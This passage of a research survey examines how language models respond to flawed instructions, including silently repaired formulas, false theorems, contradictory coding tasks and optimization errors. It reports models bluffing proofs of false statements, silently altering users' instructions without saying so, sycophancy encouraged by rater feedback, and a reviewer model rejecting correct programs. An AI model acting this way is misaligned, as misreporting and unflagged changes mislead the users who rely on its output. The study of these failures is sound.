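GPT-4o-mini's ratings fall in the same order as people's, which Cong and Rayz count as a human-like pattern. But people rated the strong illusion a full point below the sound sentence, while GPT-4o-mini rated it only 0.05 lower, far less than the usual spread of its ratings within each group (about 0.6). The model did use the lower part of the scale, giving plainly bad sentences an average of 3.05, so the strong illusion seems to have affected its ratings more than people's.

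When Cong and Rayz asked GPT-4o-mini for a one-sentence interpretation, it tended to rate sentences higher if it could summarize them simply. They take this as a sign of "good enough" reading, and they found no solid evidence that models correct errors by rational inference. They also warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its rating.

### Plausibility in sentences without an error

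Repairing a sentence requires knowledge of the world, and some models seem to use such knowledge poorly even when the sentence contains no mistake. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this with 40 ambiguous Turkish sentences. The grammar of one sentence allows either a fashion model or the fashion model's bodyguard to be the one who ran away from reporters, but the fashion model is more likely to have run. The more likely choice was the person in the bodyguard's position in half of the sentences and the person in the fashion model's position in the other half.

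After reading each sentence, 86 Turkish speakers chose who they thought it meant. They chose the person in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when common sense favoured that reading and 26.3% of the time when it did not. Karakaş tested three language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two continuations, one for each reading. A Turkish version of GPT-2 preferred the bodyguard's position in 30% of sentences, whether or not common sense favoured it. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 preferred it in 60% of sentences when common sense favoured it and 50% when it did not. Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three, preferred it less often when common sense favoured it (70%) than when it did not (90%).

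None of these differences in the models' choices was statistically significant, since each model was tested on at most 20 sentences of each kind, and Qwen3-30B on only 10. Karakaş also left out the strongest systems for Turkish. The study is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it does show that a generally capable model won't necessarily apply common sense to the structure of a sentence.

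### A language model with a separate error model

Researchers can add an error model to a language model instead of looking for one inside it. In *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, Clark, Vigly and colleagues used GPT-2 only for the prior, which is how likely a writer was to intend each sentence. A separate set of rules serves as the error model, in which a writer may skip a word, add one, or replace one with a word that looks similar, has a similar meaning or is another form of the same word.

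The program reads one word at a time and keeps 64 hypotheses about what the writer meant, which it can go back and revise. In "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic", for example, nothing suggests that "fires" is wrong until the program reaches "pumped up". It can then revise its hypotheses to include "tires". Correct words start with a weight of 10 and each of the five slips with a weight of 1, so the initial estimate is that a third of all words are wrong on average. The program adjusts this estimate for each sentence.

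Clark and colleagues did not train the program on faulty sentences or fit it to human answers. The program still interpreted nearly all plausible sentences literally and many implausible ones nonliterally, and it was more likely to restore a dropped word than to remove an added one, as people are. It was worse at predicting which of two possible corrections people would choose. For example, a reader can correct "The cause of the problem were investigated" by changing either "cause" or "were". The program's preferences correlated at 0.48 with people's, while two halves of the human data correlated at 0.83 with each other.

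The error model has no rule for swapping two words, so the program would have to treat "The ball kicked the girl" as at least two separate errors. That makes it poorly suited to reversals. But the program does calculate the probability that the writer made a mistake at each word, and a programmer could use these probabilities to show the writer what the program had changed. ChatGPT's "yes" about the daughter doesn't include this information.

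### Why the results disagree

Newer models may well follow grammar more closely and repair fewer sentences than early chatbots did, but no study here gave the same sentences and prompt to a series of models from different years. Models released within about a year of each other can also behave differently. GPT-4o shifted towards the plausible reading specifically when it had to do sums, but GPT-4.1 did not, and Emura and Sugawara could not explain the difference.

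Working through a problem before answering probably helps a model stay literal, because a model that first writes down who did what to whom is less likely to rely on what usually happens. OpenAI built o3-mini and o4-mini to reason this way, and they made very few mistakes even while solving sums. But these models differ from GPT-4o in other ways, and Emura and Sugawara did not compare the same model with and without such reasoning. The model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in the Turkish study could not reason first, because Karakaş only measured the probability of ready-made continuations.

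Measuring probabilities and asking for answers can give different results for the same sentences. GPT-4o-mini's ratings put the comparative illusions in the same order as people's did, but the surprisals Cong and Rayz measured in other models did not do so reliably. A low probability is hard to interpret because it can come from an absurd meaning, a grammatical fault or a rare word. It also doesn't show which meaning the model would act on. An answer is better evidence of that, but it depends on the question and on any examples in the prompt.

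Some models may also have been trained on the test material. Cai and colleagues checked for this by leaving out two sentences that the 2013 article quotes, and the results hardly changed. But the other sentences came from the same study, so they could also have been in the training text. The risk is greater for the sentence about head injuries, which linguists have been explaining in print since 1979. A current model could give its literal meaning by repeating one of those explanations. New sentences with the same structure would make a fairer test.

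### What a yes or no can show

The ChatGPT experiments with the candle sentence and the experiments with the sums allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. As with people, a "yes" shows that a model adopted the repaired reading, but not whether it detected the missing "to". These tests therefore can't distinguish silent repair from repair that the model would have reported if the answer format had allowed it.

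A literal answer is just as hard to interpret. If a model says that the cocktail blended the bartender, it may have missed the absurdity, or it may be correctly reporting what an absurd sentence says. The example with the refrigerator and the carpenter indicated to the models that the researchers wanted literal answers. People also answer literally when they suspect the nonsense is deliberate, and then correct it a moment later when asked to.

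Answering a question about a sentence is also different from carrying out a request. Suppose the clinic manager writes "Book routine patients before urgent ones". A model asked which patients the note puts first should say the routine ones. If the same model is asked to fill tomorrow's slots, it might book the urgent patients first, follow the note, or ask the manager what she meant, and its literal answer to the question doesn't predict which. A repaired answer, that the note puts urgent patients first, is more worrying because it misreports the text and the manager would have no reason to check it.

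The sentences in these experiments are also much stranger than most mistakes in a specification, so ChatGPT's rate of 92% is weak evidence of how often it would have corrected a swapped weight.

None of these six studies gave a model the students-and-professors problem or asked it to write any other relation as an equation. A good test would need to measure separately whether a model can write S = 6P from the sentence and whether it notices that something is wrong when a person has already written 6S = P. The original wording would prove little, because the problem has been in print for decades and a model may remember the answer. A researcher could change the nouns and numbers and include some unusual but correct statements, such as one that a research institute has six times as many professors as students. A model that wrote S = 6P for that institute would be over-correcting.

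## What instruction-following models do with a wrong instruction

When the clinic manager sends a model "Minimize U + 5R" and asks for tomorrow's schedule, a yes or no about the formula won't give her the appointments she wants. The model can respond in five ways. How well each one works depends on whether she swapped the weights by mistake or chose them because a neighbouring hospital sees the urgent patients.

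| Response | What the model does | If she meant urgent patients first | If she meant U + 5R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out as written | Books ten routine patients | Ten urgent patients wait | Right schedule |
| Repair it silently | Books the ten urgent patients | Right schedule, but the formula stays wrong | Wrong schedule, with no hint of the reason |
| Repair it and report | Books the urgent patients and tells her that it swapped the weights | Right schedule, and she can correct the formula | Wrong schedule, but she can undo the change |
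| Ask | Books nobody until she answers | Right schedule after a delay | Right schedule after a delay |
| Decline | Refuses to use the formula | No schedule | No schedule |

A model can also follow the formula and add a warning, which leaves the schedule wrong but gives her a chance to stop it.

If the formula has a proportion error, such as 0.5U + R, the model, like the receptionist, can book the urgent patients without knowing the right weight. If the manager also wants the formula saved for next week, the model has to guess the weight or ask for it. With 50U + R, the schedule comes out right despite the wrong weight, and the number would be corrected only if the model asked about it or warned the manager.

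### How the tests score a silent repair

Most experiments that plant errors in requests use mathematics or programming. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a language model rewrite problems from 2025 competitions so that the statement to be proved was false. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and removed meaningless or obvious cases. In one original problem, the task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. In the altered version, the task is to prove that it has none, which is a reversal error.

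*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which uses statements from the abstracts of new research papers. Sometimes the researchers reverse an implication, so that "A implies B" becomes "B implies A".

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,800 altered programming problems. A third contain an inserted false comment or hint. The rest have information deleted, which makes them incomplete rather than wrong, and the paper's overall rates combine the two groups. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) uses vague, incomplete and self-contradictory rewrites of the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming tasks. Only the self-contradictory versions are relevant here.

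| Test | Altered requests | Models | A silent repair counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | 504 | 10 | Success | Models "proved" 29.0% to 70.2% of the false theorems |
| BrokenArXiv, in *Beyond Benchmarks* | 87 | 7 in the main comparison | Half a success | Models earned 4.5% to 71.7% of the points |
| Li and colleagues | 1,800, a third of them wrong | 15 | Failure | Models reported 12% to 57% of the faults unprompted |
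| Larbi and colleagues | 164 and 974 | 7 | Success | 4.3% to 26.7% of the programs passed |

A model that silently repaired every error would get full marks on Petrov's and Larbi's tests, half marks on BrokenArXiv and zero on Li's test. A model that reported every error and did nothing else would get zero on Larbi's test and full marks on the others. Scores can't be compared across tests, because a high score on one may reflect behaviour that another penalizes.

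### Proofs of false statements

In the experiment by Petrov and colleagues, GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still produced a proof of the false theorem in 29.0% of cases, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Except for Grok-4-Fast, the models very rarely repaired the statement silently. When they did not accept the error, they nearly always told the user that the statement was false. In the sentence tests, by contrast, an early ChatGPT had repaired most of the odd sentences it read. Common sense was enough to repair a sentence about a candle and a daughter, but finding the true version of an olympiad theorem takes more than that.

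The difficulty of the mathematics explains only part of the problem. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original, and still accepted 21.5% when it had solved it.

BrokenArXiv gives the model a false statement with a simple prompt that begins "Try to prove the following statement". An answer earns no points if it claims to prove the false statement, one if it repairs the statement without saying so, and two otherwise, including when the model admits it can't find a proof. A silent repair earns nothing if the new statement is still plainly false. GPT-5.5 earned 71.7% of the points, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

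These scores are shares of points, so they don't show how often each type of response occurred. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 earned all its points through silent repairs, at least 91% of its answers earned nothing. For GPT-5.5, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 28%, depending on how often it repaired silently. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about a month apart, so results on this test can change quickly and may not hold for newer models.

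The researchers also asked three models to label 56 true statements and their false versions as true or false. The right-hand column below is derived from the models' accuracy on the true statements.

| Model | False statements it called false | True statements it called false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.7% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 47.3% |

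Step 3.5 Flash evidently could not tell the two kinds of statement apart. It could still have earned full marks on the main test by admitting that it had no proof, so its low score there also reflects bluffing. Gemini could often tell them apart when asked to, but it earned only 13.8% of the points on the same statements when asked to try to prove them.

Letting the models criticize and revise their proofs up to twice raised Gemini's score to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, but hardly changed GLM 5.1's. The models still failed mainly because they tried to fix the proof instead of rejecting the statement.

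A model can compute U + 5R exactly as written, and the manager might want it to, whereas no valid proof of a false theorem exists. Following the formula is therefore more reasonable than "proving" a false theorem, so the clinic error might get through more often. But spotting it requires only some knowledge of what "urgent" means. Petrov and colleagues also left out errors that were easy to refute, including many altered inequalities, so their test probably contains errors that are harder to spot than the ones people make by accident.

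### Programs from contradictory descriptions

In a study by Larbi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 73.8% of the 164 HumanEval tasks when given the original descriptions, and for 6.7%, or 11 tasks, when given contradictory ones. All seven models in the study fell below 10% on the contradictory descriptions. The models were already fairly old, and the study judged their programs with the original tests, so a model passed only if it guessed the original meaning and its output contained nothing that interfered with the tests.

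Expecting the model to guess the original task was sometimes unreasonable. In one example, the original task asked for a function that calculates the volume of a triangular prism, and the contradictory version also asked for a formula in words. The model returned both and failed. A human programmer might well have done the same or asked for clarification. The 6.7% therefore measures how often GPT-4 happened to arrive at the original task, and is poor evidence of its tendency to repair errors.

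GPT-4's programs for the contradictory HumanEval descriptions ran without crashing 95% of the time, but 89% gave wrong results. A user who checked only that the programs ran would have missed most of the errors.

Li and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the model reported it, so a model that ignored a false hint and wrote the right program was counted as having missed it. Without prompting, DeepSeek-R1 reported 57% of the faults, GPT-4 reported 23% and o4-mini reported 12%. The low figure for o4-mini fits its behaviour in the sentence tests, where it stuck closely to the grammar even when the result was absurd, but it could also mean that o4-mini often worked around the faults without mentioning them.

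It can be hard to plant only one error in a question. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) gives an example about a 10 by 4 metre garden surrounded by a path 1 metre wide. The altered question subtracts 1 from each dimension and gets a path area of 13 square metres. According to the accompanying explanation, the width should be added. But a path on all four sides adds 2 metres to each dimension, so the outer rectangle is 12 by 6 metres and the path covers 32 square metres. A model that only changed the minus to a plus would get 11 × 5 − 40 = 15, which is still wrong. The example contains both a reversal error and a proportion error, but its explanation mentions only the reversal.

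### What happens when the prompt asks for a check

Many models find far more errors when told to look for them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an instruction to check the problem for errors raised the reporting rate from 23% to 81% for GPT-4.1 and from 12% to 71% for o4-mini. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which tested 15 models on flawed premises, also found that most depended heavily on such prompts. The models often caught obvious contradictions but missed deeper errors and errors in a procedure. Some spotted a flaw but did not mention it in the answer.

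A model told to check a problem for errors may fix an error without reporting it. When Petrov and colleagues told models to make sure a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1 went along with about 36% of the false theorems, down from 70% without that instruction. Most of the improvement across models came from cases where the model noticed the error and proved the right theorem without telling the user. Someone who wants to hear about errors should probably ask the model both to check for them and to report them.

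*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. The main difficulty was detecting the flaw. Once a model had done so, it could usually locate the flaw and choose a suitable response. On 400 pairs of requests, each with a flawed and a sound version, the models detected 49.45% of the flaws and wrongly flagged only 0.55% of the sound requests. Their detection rate was much better than Gemini's 18.7% on research mathematics, presumably because it is easier to tell whether a request for a film or a restaurant makes sense.

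### What the developers' rules leave open

OpenAI's guidance to consider the user's intent and Anthropic's guidance to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" don't settle what the model should tell the user afterwards. The closest rule is Anthropic's that Claude should point out bugs but doesn't necessarily have to fix them. By that standard, a model that quietly swapped the manager's weights would have made an optional fix but failed to report the error as expected.

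Other rules favour obedience. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants the model to do what users and developers ask, apart from certain categories of request that call for refusal or extra caution. One category is harmful instructions, such as a request for help carrying out a violent act. A formula that makes urgent patients wait could do harm, but it is not much like those examples, and if the model refused, the clinic would have no schedule.

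OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this obedience. If models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Models should therefore follow the applicable instructions "even when some people might disagree with the result". This rule protects the manager who really wants routine patients first, but it doesn't help the one who wrote the formula backwards, because she disagrees with the result herself. The rule rightly leaves the decision to her, but the model still has to work out what she decided.

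Developers report that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 read instructions more literally than their predecessors. If this extends to wrong instructions, these models will carry out more of them as written. Literal reading could also make a model better at reporting errors, since it has to register what the text says before it can notice anything odd. None of the tests above compares a model with its more literal successor on requests that a person would want corrected.

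### How training pulls both ways

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Suppose a rater sees two schedules for U + 5R, one with the urgent patients first and one with the routine patients first. If she thinks urgent patients should come first, she will prefer the first schedule, perhaps without noticing that it departs from the formula. A reward model that learns from her choices will favour answers that guess the intention. It is less likely to favour answers that report the error, because a report makes the answer longer and draws attention to something she had missed.

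Ratings can also reward going along with an error. Petrov and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others on sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false claims. That research attributes sycophancy partly to human feedback that favours persuasive answers over true ones. A fluent proof of a false theorem may persuade a rater who can't check it. Whether ratings encourage repair therefore depends on whether the rater can recognise the right answer.

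Tests of exact compliance favor literal execution instead. A program can check automatically whether an answer has at most 100 words or whether a schedule minimizes U + 5R. It can't check the answer against what the manager meant, so a silent repair fails and so does a question. Tests of working code can favor either the literal reading or the repair, depending on whether the person who wrote them worked from the wrong description or from the original intention. If a developer trained a model on the contradictory descriptions of Larbi and colleagues and kept the original tests, the model would earn points for a lucky guess and none for pointing out the contradiction.

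Wrong instructions are probably also too rare to have much effect on either kind of training. Suppose 1 request in 100 is wrong. A model that always follows the wording does what the writers wanted 99 times. A model that repairs the wrong request but also changes 2 of the 99 right ones does what the writers wanted only 98 times, so even raters who cared only about intention would prefer the literal model overall.

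Petrov and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of sound problems and false theorems that it had answered well. The improvement was negligible unless at least 80% of the examples were false theorems. With 90%, the share of false theorems it "proved" fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, and it solved slightly more ordinary problems. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes how a language model can produce more such material by planning a contradiction and rewriting a sound problem around it. A model trained on these contradictory problems might still accept U + 5R, though, because it contradicts nothing in the text.

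### Silent repair or a report

The argument for silent repair is that it is quick. The manager gets her schedule at once and doesn't have to read about a slip she would easily have corrected herself. Checking for errors also makes answers longer. When Li and colleagues told models to look for errors, GPT-4.1-mini's average answer grew to 601 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 247 for the original problems. DeepSeek-R1's grew from 1,756 to 2,734. But much of this increase probably comes from looking for the error, which a model that repairs silently also has to do. Reporting the error may take only a sentence, such as "I put urgent patients first because the weights in your formula seem to be swapped".

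If 1 request in 100 is wrong, a model with the average detection and false-alarm rates from *RPCBench* will raise about 103 alarms in 10,000 requests, 49 of them correct and 54 false. Most people could tolerate that. With Gemini's rates on research mathematics, there would be 61 correct alarms and about 1,850 false ones, and users would soon stop reading them.

This is an argument against silent repair. If the model silently repaired every error it suspected, those 1,850 false alarms would become 1,850 changes to correct requests, and the users would not know. If the model reports the change instead, the reader spends a moment checking it and can undo it. A model that is often wrong about errors should therefore leave the text alone and mention its doubts only when they are strong.

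People who use programming assistants complain about changes they did not ask for. *Wink* (2026), which describes a way to get coding agents back on track, classes unrequested changes as misbehaviour, partly because users may have to step in and reverse them. It also counts failing to follow the user's "explicit instructions and intent" as misbehaviour. An agent given a wrong instruction will therefore either make an unrequested change or fail to follow the user's intent, unless it asks.

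The main drawback of a model silently correcting a wrong instruction is that the error stays in the text, as it did when the receptionist corrected for it. If an older model always booked the urgent patients first, the manager has good reason to think the formula works. When the clinic switches to a model that follows prompts more literally, the order of the schedule immediately reverses, and she will probably blame the new model.

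Silent repair does the least damage when the writer uses the instruction only once and can see the result. If the manager asks for a list with "the least urgent at the top, so that I can phone the urgent ones first", a model can put the urgent patients at the top. She'll see the order at a glance, and nobody will use the sentence again. But if she intends to keep a formula, or can't easily check a result, the model should add a sentence telling her what it repaired.

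Reporting is too late if the model has already acted. A draft schedule can wait for the manager's approval, but if the model also texts the patients, they will have changed their plans by the time her correction reaches them. In that case the model should ask before it sends anything, even though she loses the time she hoped to save. Reporting also doesn't help if nobody reads the report. If the model passes its schedule straight to the booking system, its note about the swapped weights may end up unread in a log.

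## Language models that turn flawed text into code

A model that books tomorrow's appointments uses the manager's formula once. If she asks it to write a booking program instead, the model reads "Minimize U + 5R" once, and a literal machine runs the resulting code every morning. The model has to fix any flaw in the formula while writing the code, because the finished program cannot interpret what "urgent" means.

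The model may also get a correct formula and spoil it. In the table, the manager always wants urgent patients first.

| Her formula | What the model does | What the program does | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| U + 5R (wrong) | Copies it | Turns urgent patients away | Wrong text and wrong code that agree |
| U + 5R (wrong) | Repairs it silently | Books urgent patients first | Wrong text, right code |
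| U + 5R (wrong) | Repairs it and reports | Books urgent patients first | Right code and a note, so she can correct the text |
| U + 5R (wrong) | Repairs it wrongly, as 5U + 5R | Ignores urgency | Wrong text and differently wrong code |
| 5U + R (right) | Keeps it | Books urgent patients first | Right text, right code |
| 5U + R (right) | Corrupts it, as U + 5R | Turns urgent patients away | Right text, wrong code |

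If a model copies an error from a manager's text into the code, a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong, because they agree. If the model fixes the error without saying so, she'll find a mismatch and might change the code to restore the error.

Most of the evidence concerns the last two rows. Researchers usually give a model a correct description and count the errors in what it writes.

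### Errors in machine-written objectives and constraints

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that turn a business problem described in ordinary words into a formulation (an objective with its variables and constraints) and then into code. Experts in operations research, the mathematics of planning decisions, sorted the possible errors into 83 types. Several are reversal errors, such as maximizing instead of minimizing, a wrong sign on one term, or an inequality that points the wrong way. In one example, a minus sign in front of a penalty makes a warehouse program choose plans with more shortages. Another type is attaching a coefficient to the wrong variable, as the clinic manager did with her 5.

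The list also includes wrong units and scales. An electricity bill should be the price per kilowatt-hour times the power in kilowatts times the time in hours. If the code works in half-hour periods and leaves out the time, the bill is twice what it should be.

Thirteen language models each worked on the same 484 problems, producing 6,292 outputs. The experts found errors in 2,084 of them, about a third. The error rate ranged from 14.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6% for the small Qwen3-4b. Errors appeared in the variables of 1,126 outputs, the code of 675, the constraints of 571 and the objective of only 92, 35 of which came from a single model.

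At most 1.5% of the formulations therefore had a reversed objective. A reversal that appeared only in the code would count as a code error instead. The figures don't separate reversed inequalities from missing constraints, so they give no overall rate for reversal errors.

Li and colleagues also built two detectors from the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. One reads the description, formulation and code in a single pass. The other, OptArgus, divides the work among specialists for the objective, variables, constraints and code, then merges their findings.

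| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct outputs: share with a false alarm | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| 1,266 outputs with one planted error: first finding names the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same outputs: first finding names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 real outputs: F1 score for any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| The same outputs: F1 score for errors in the objective | 0.404 | 0.541 |

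The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. If the two were equally common, a score of 0.541 would mean that OptArgus found 54% of the objective errors and 54% of its alarms about objectives were right. When the researchers removed the specialists' detailed instructions, this score fell to 0.020. Dividing the work among specialists evidently isn't enough unless each one also has precise rules for what counts as an error.

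Both detectors check a model's output against the description. They would count U + 5R as correct if the model copied it from the manager's note, and would count it as an error if the model changed the formula to 5U + R without saying so.

### Right answers from wrong formulations

Developers often test a formulation by running it and comparing the best value it reaches with a known answer. In the data from Li and colleagues, 580 of the 4,788 outputs that reached the right value, or 12%, still contained an error. The share ranged from 1.0% to 31.1% depending on the model.

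In the clinic example, the best schedule on an ordinary day turns away no urgent patients, so 5U + R and 50U + R both give a cost of 20. The test would miss this tenfold error, but it would catch U + 5R, which gives 60.

The test can also fail a formulation that leads to the right decision. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a company that makes two dog foods, Meaties and Yummies. After costs, a pack of Meaties earns $0.65 and a pack of Yummies $0.45, but a language model wrote $1.15 and $0.65. Both pairs of numbers give the same best plan, 50,000 packs of Meaties and 100,000 of Yummies. With the wrong numbers, though, the company would expect a monthly profit of $122,500 instead of $77,500.

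A reversed sign can go unnoticed in the same way as the weight of 50. Wu and colleagues checked by hand all 359 outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash that had reached the right value, and found errors in four. One had swapped the signs of shortage and surplus in a stock calculation, so unmet demand wasn't penalized. The company in that problem could meet all its demand, so the penalty was zero either way. The same code could give a bad plan if supplies ran short.

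In *DualSchool*, Klamkin, Deza and colleagues (2025) asked language models to convert an optimization problem into its dual, a second problem with the same best value. In their example, a factory chooses how many doors and tables to make so as to maximize profit, within limits on wood and steel. The dual sets prices for the wood and steel and minimizes the total value of the stock. A correct conversion has to change "maximize" to "minimize" and each "at most" to "at least". A model that simply returned the original problem would pass a test that checked only the best value.

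The small and medium-sized open models in the study could state the conversion procedure but did not apply it reliably, even to problems with two variables. They also had trouble recognizing and correcting errors the researchers had planted. These were 2025 models, and larger or newer ones may do much better. Still, a model's correct explanation of a rule is weak evidence that its code follows the rule.

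### Repairs that fix some outputs and break others

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models can repair their own earlier formulations. Each model worked either from a plain prompt to find and fix errors or within a system called OPT-Kraken. The researchers counted how many wrong outputs became right and how many right ones became wrong.

| Model | Method | Wrong outputs made right | Right outputs made wrong |
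|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Plain prompt | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Plain prompt | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OPT-Kraken | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain prompt | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OPT-Kraken | 29.9% | 0.0% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol broke almost as many outputs as it fixed, and its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. With OPT-Kraken, its accuracy rose to 65.7%.

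OPT-Kraken first extracts the requirements from the description, with an exact quotation for each, and compares them with the formulation and the code. It then restricts the repair to a list of permitted edits. In one example the description requires 5B ≥ 2A, but both the formulation and the code have 5B ≤ 2A, so the repair may only reverse the inequality. A separate check compares the result with the description, and the system keeps the old version if the new one fails.

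More elaborate prompting without such limits did not help much. Wu and colleagues tried two methods on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Step-by-step checking fixed 25.6% of the wrong outputs but broke 2.8% of the right ones. Using separate stages for diagnosis, repair and review fixed 26.7% but broke 8.4%, which left accuracy slightly lower than with the plain prompt.

These rates depend on the final values, so they have the same weakness as that test. In a separate blind review of 330 outputs that had originally given a wrong value, experts compared each output with its description before and after repair by OPT-Kraken. The number that matched their descriptions rose from 9 to 171.

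OPT-Kraken's classification of its findings gives a rough idea of how common reversals and scale errors are. Between 0.3% and 7.1% of the findings were a wrong goal or direction, depending on which system wrote the formulation, and at most 1.2% were errors of unit or time scale. Reversed constraints are counted in other categories, together with different kinds of mistakes.

A few of the descriptions were faulty, and the reviewers' decisions show what the study counts as a good repair. One description required a total of 500 that no solution could reach. The language model wrote "at least 500", and the reviewers marked this as wrong. In another, supply and demand could not be reconciled, and the reviewers accepted a formulation that reproduced the impossible problem. They left nine cases undecided because the description contradicted itself or didn't settle the point. By these standards,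 silently repairing U + 5R would also be an error.

Machine-written reward functions are harder to assess. The comparison of iterative reward design described earlier found that a trained policy can score well and still move unnaturally or press too hard on a patient. We can't tell from those results how often the model wrote a wrong sign or weight. The closest substitute here is an objective for a planning problem, but that can usually be checked against a number, which isn't available for a reward for natural walking.

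### Models that reject correct code

A second language model that reviews the code may find faults that aren't there. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a task description with a correct program and asked whether the program met the description. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for corrected code as well if the verdict was negative. The table shows how often the models accepted the correct programs from HumanEval.

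| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct programs when it only had to judge them, and 89% when it also had to explain and fix them. The prompt that requested a fix asked for the verdict first, so the request alone seems to have made GPT-4o look for something to fix. The other models' rejection rates changed much less. On two other sets of programs, asking for an explanation sometimes helped, raising Claude's acceptance rate on MBPP from 56.9% to 66.1%.

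Jin and Chen recovered much of the loss by asking for a comparison instead of a fix. The model had to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval programs, but Gemini's rate on MBPP fell from 66.5% to 62.5%.

Every program in these tests was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The results don't show whether the comparison prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or merely less critical. The models are also old. With a plain repair prompt, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol broke only 6.6% of the correct outputs, but this figure measures broken outputs rather than false alarms, which do harm only if they lead to a bad change. OPT-Kraken marked 53 correct outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash for closer examination, and only two ended up wrong.

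A reviewing model that flags half of all correct programs would be nearly useless to the clinic, even if it caught every reversed weight, because the manager would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Whether errors become harder to see

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to build interactive pages for business questions, such as what happens to profit if marketing spending rises by 15% in one region. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of attempts produced no working page. Working pages often left out or misrepresented the objective (in up to 77.5% of the cases that had one) or the constraints (up to 58.2%).

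Users can tell that something went wrong when a page fails to load. Faulty pages that do load have sliders and charts that respond normally, and Gathani and colleagues write that the errors in these pages surface only when someone reads the code line by line. This is a judgement about the code, and the error rates don't measure how many users would notice.

The researchers then had the models first write a short specification, with named entries such as the objective and the constraints, and built the page from that. About 52% of these specifications were correct on the first attempt, and repairs to particular entries raised this to 80%. An error in a named entry is easier to find than the same error spread through a page of code. The manager would also benefit if the model showed her a line such as "counts five times as much: routine patients" before it wrote the program.

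A machine-written check can also give false reassurance. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 models to turn descriptions of 40 programs into formal conditions that say which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct. No model got all 40 right. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong conditions that the researchers' hand-made tests would have accepted. The paper gives the example of a condition that is too weak because it only requires a sorting program's output to be as long as its input. A program that sorted the list in the wrong order would meet this condition and be labeled "verified".

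It is less certain that fluent code hides a reversed weight from a human reviewer. A model that receives U + 5R might add a comment stating the clinic's usual aim, and a reviewer might trust it, as in the earlier example with a programmer's own comment. The tidy layout might also make her less suspicious. But the model could just as well describe what its code does:

```
# Refusing one routine patient counts as much as refusing five urgent ones
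cost = urgent_refused + 5 * routine_refused
```

That comment makes the error much easier to see than it was in the manager's bare formula. So whether models hide or expose errors may depend largely on whether their comments describe the code or the presumed intention. None of these studies compared how often reviewers spot the same reversed weight in a person's formula and in a model's code. The eye-tracking experiment on code review found neither more thorough reviews nor a sharp decline in thoroughness when code was labeled as machine-written.

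Even reviewers who are as careful as before might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, simply because those errors are harder to spot. A model probably repairs the most obvious mistakes first, such as "maximize" written for "minimize", and leaves those that look plausible.

### An illustration with 1,000 texts

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people write 1,000 formulas and 50 of them are wrong. If programmers copy the formulas into code as written and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 20 wrong formulas remain in the code.

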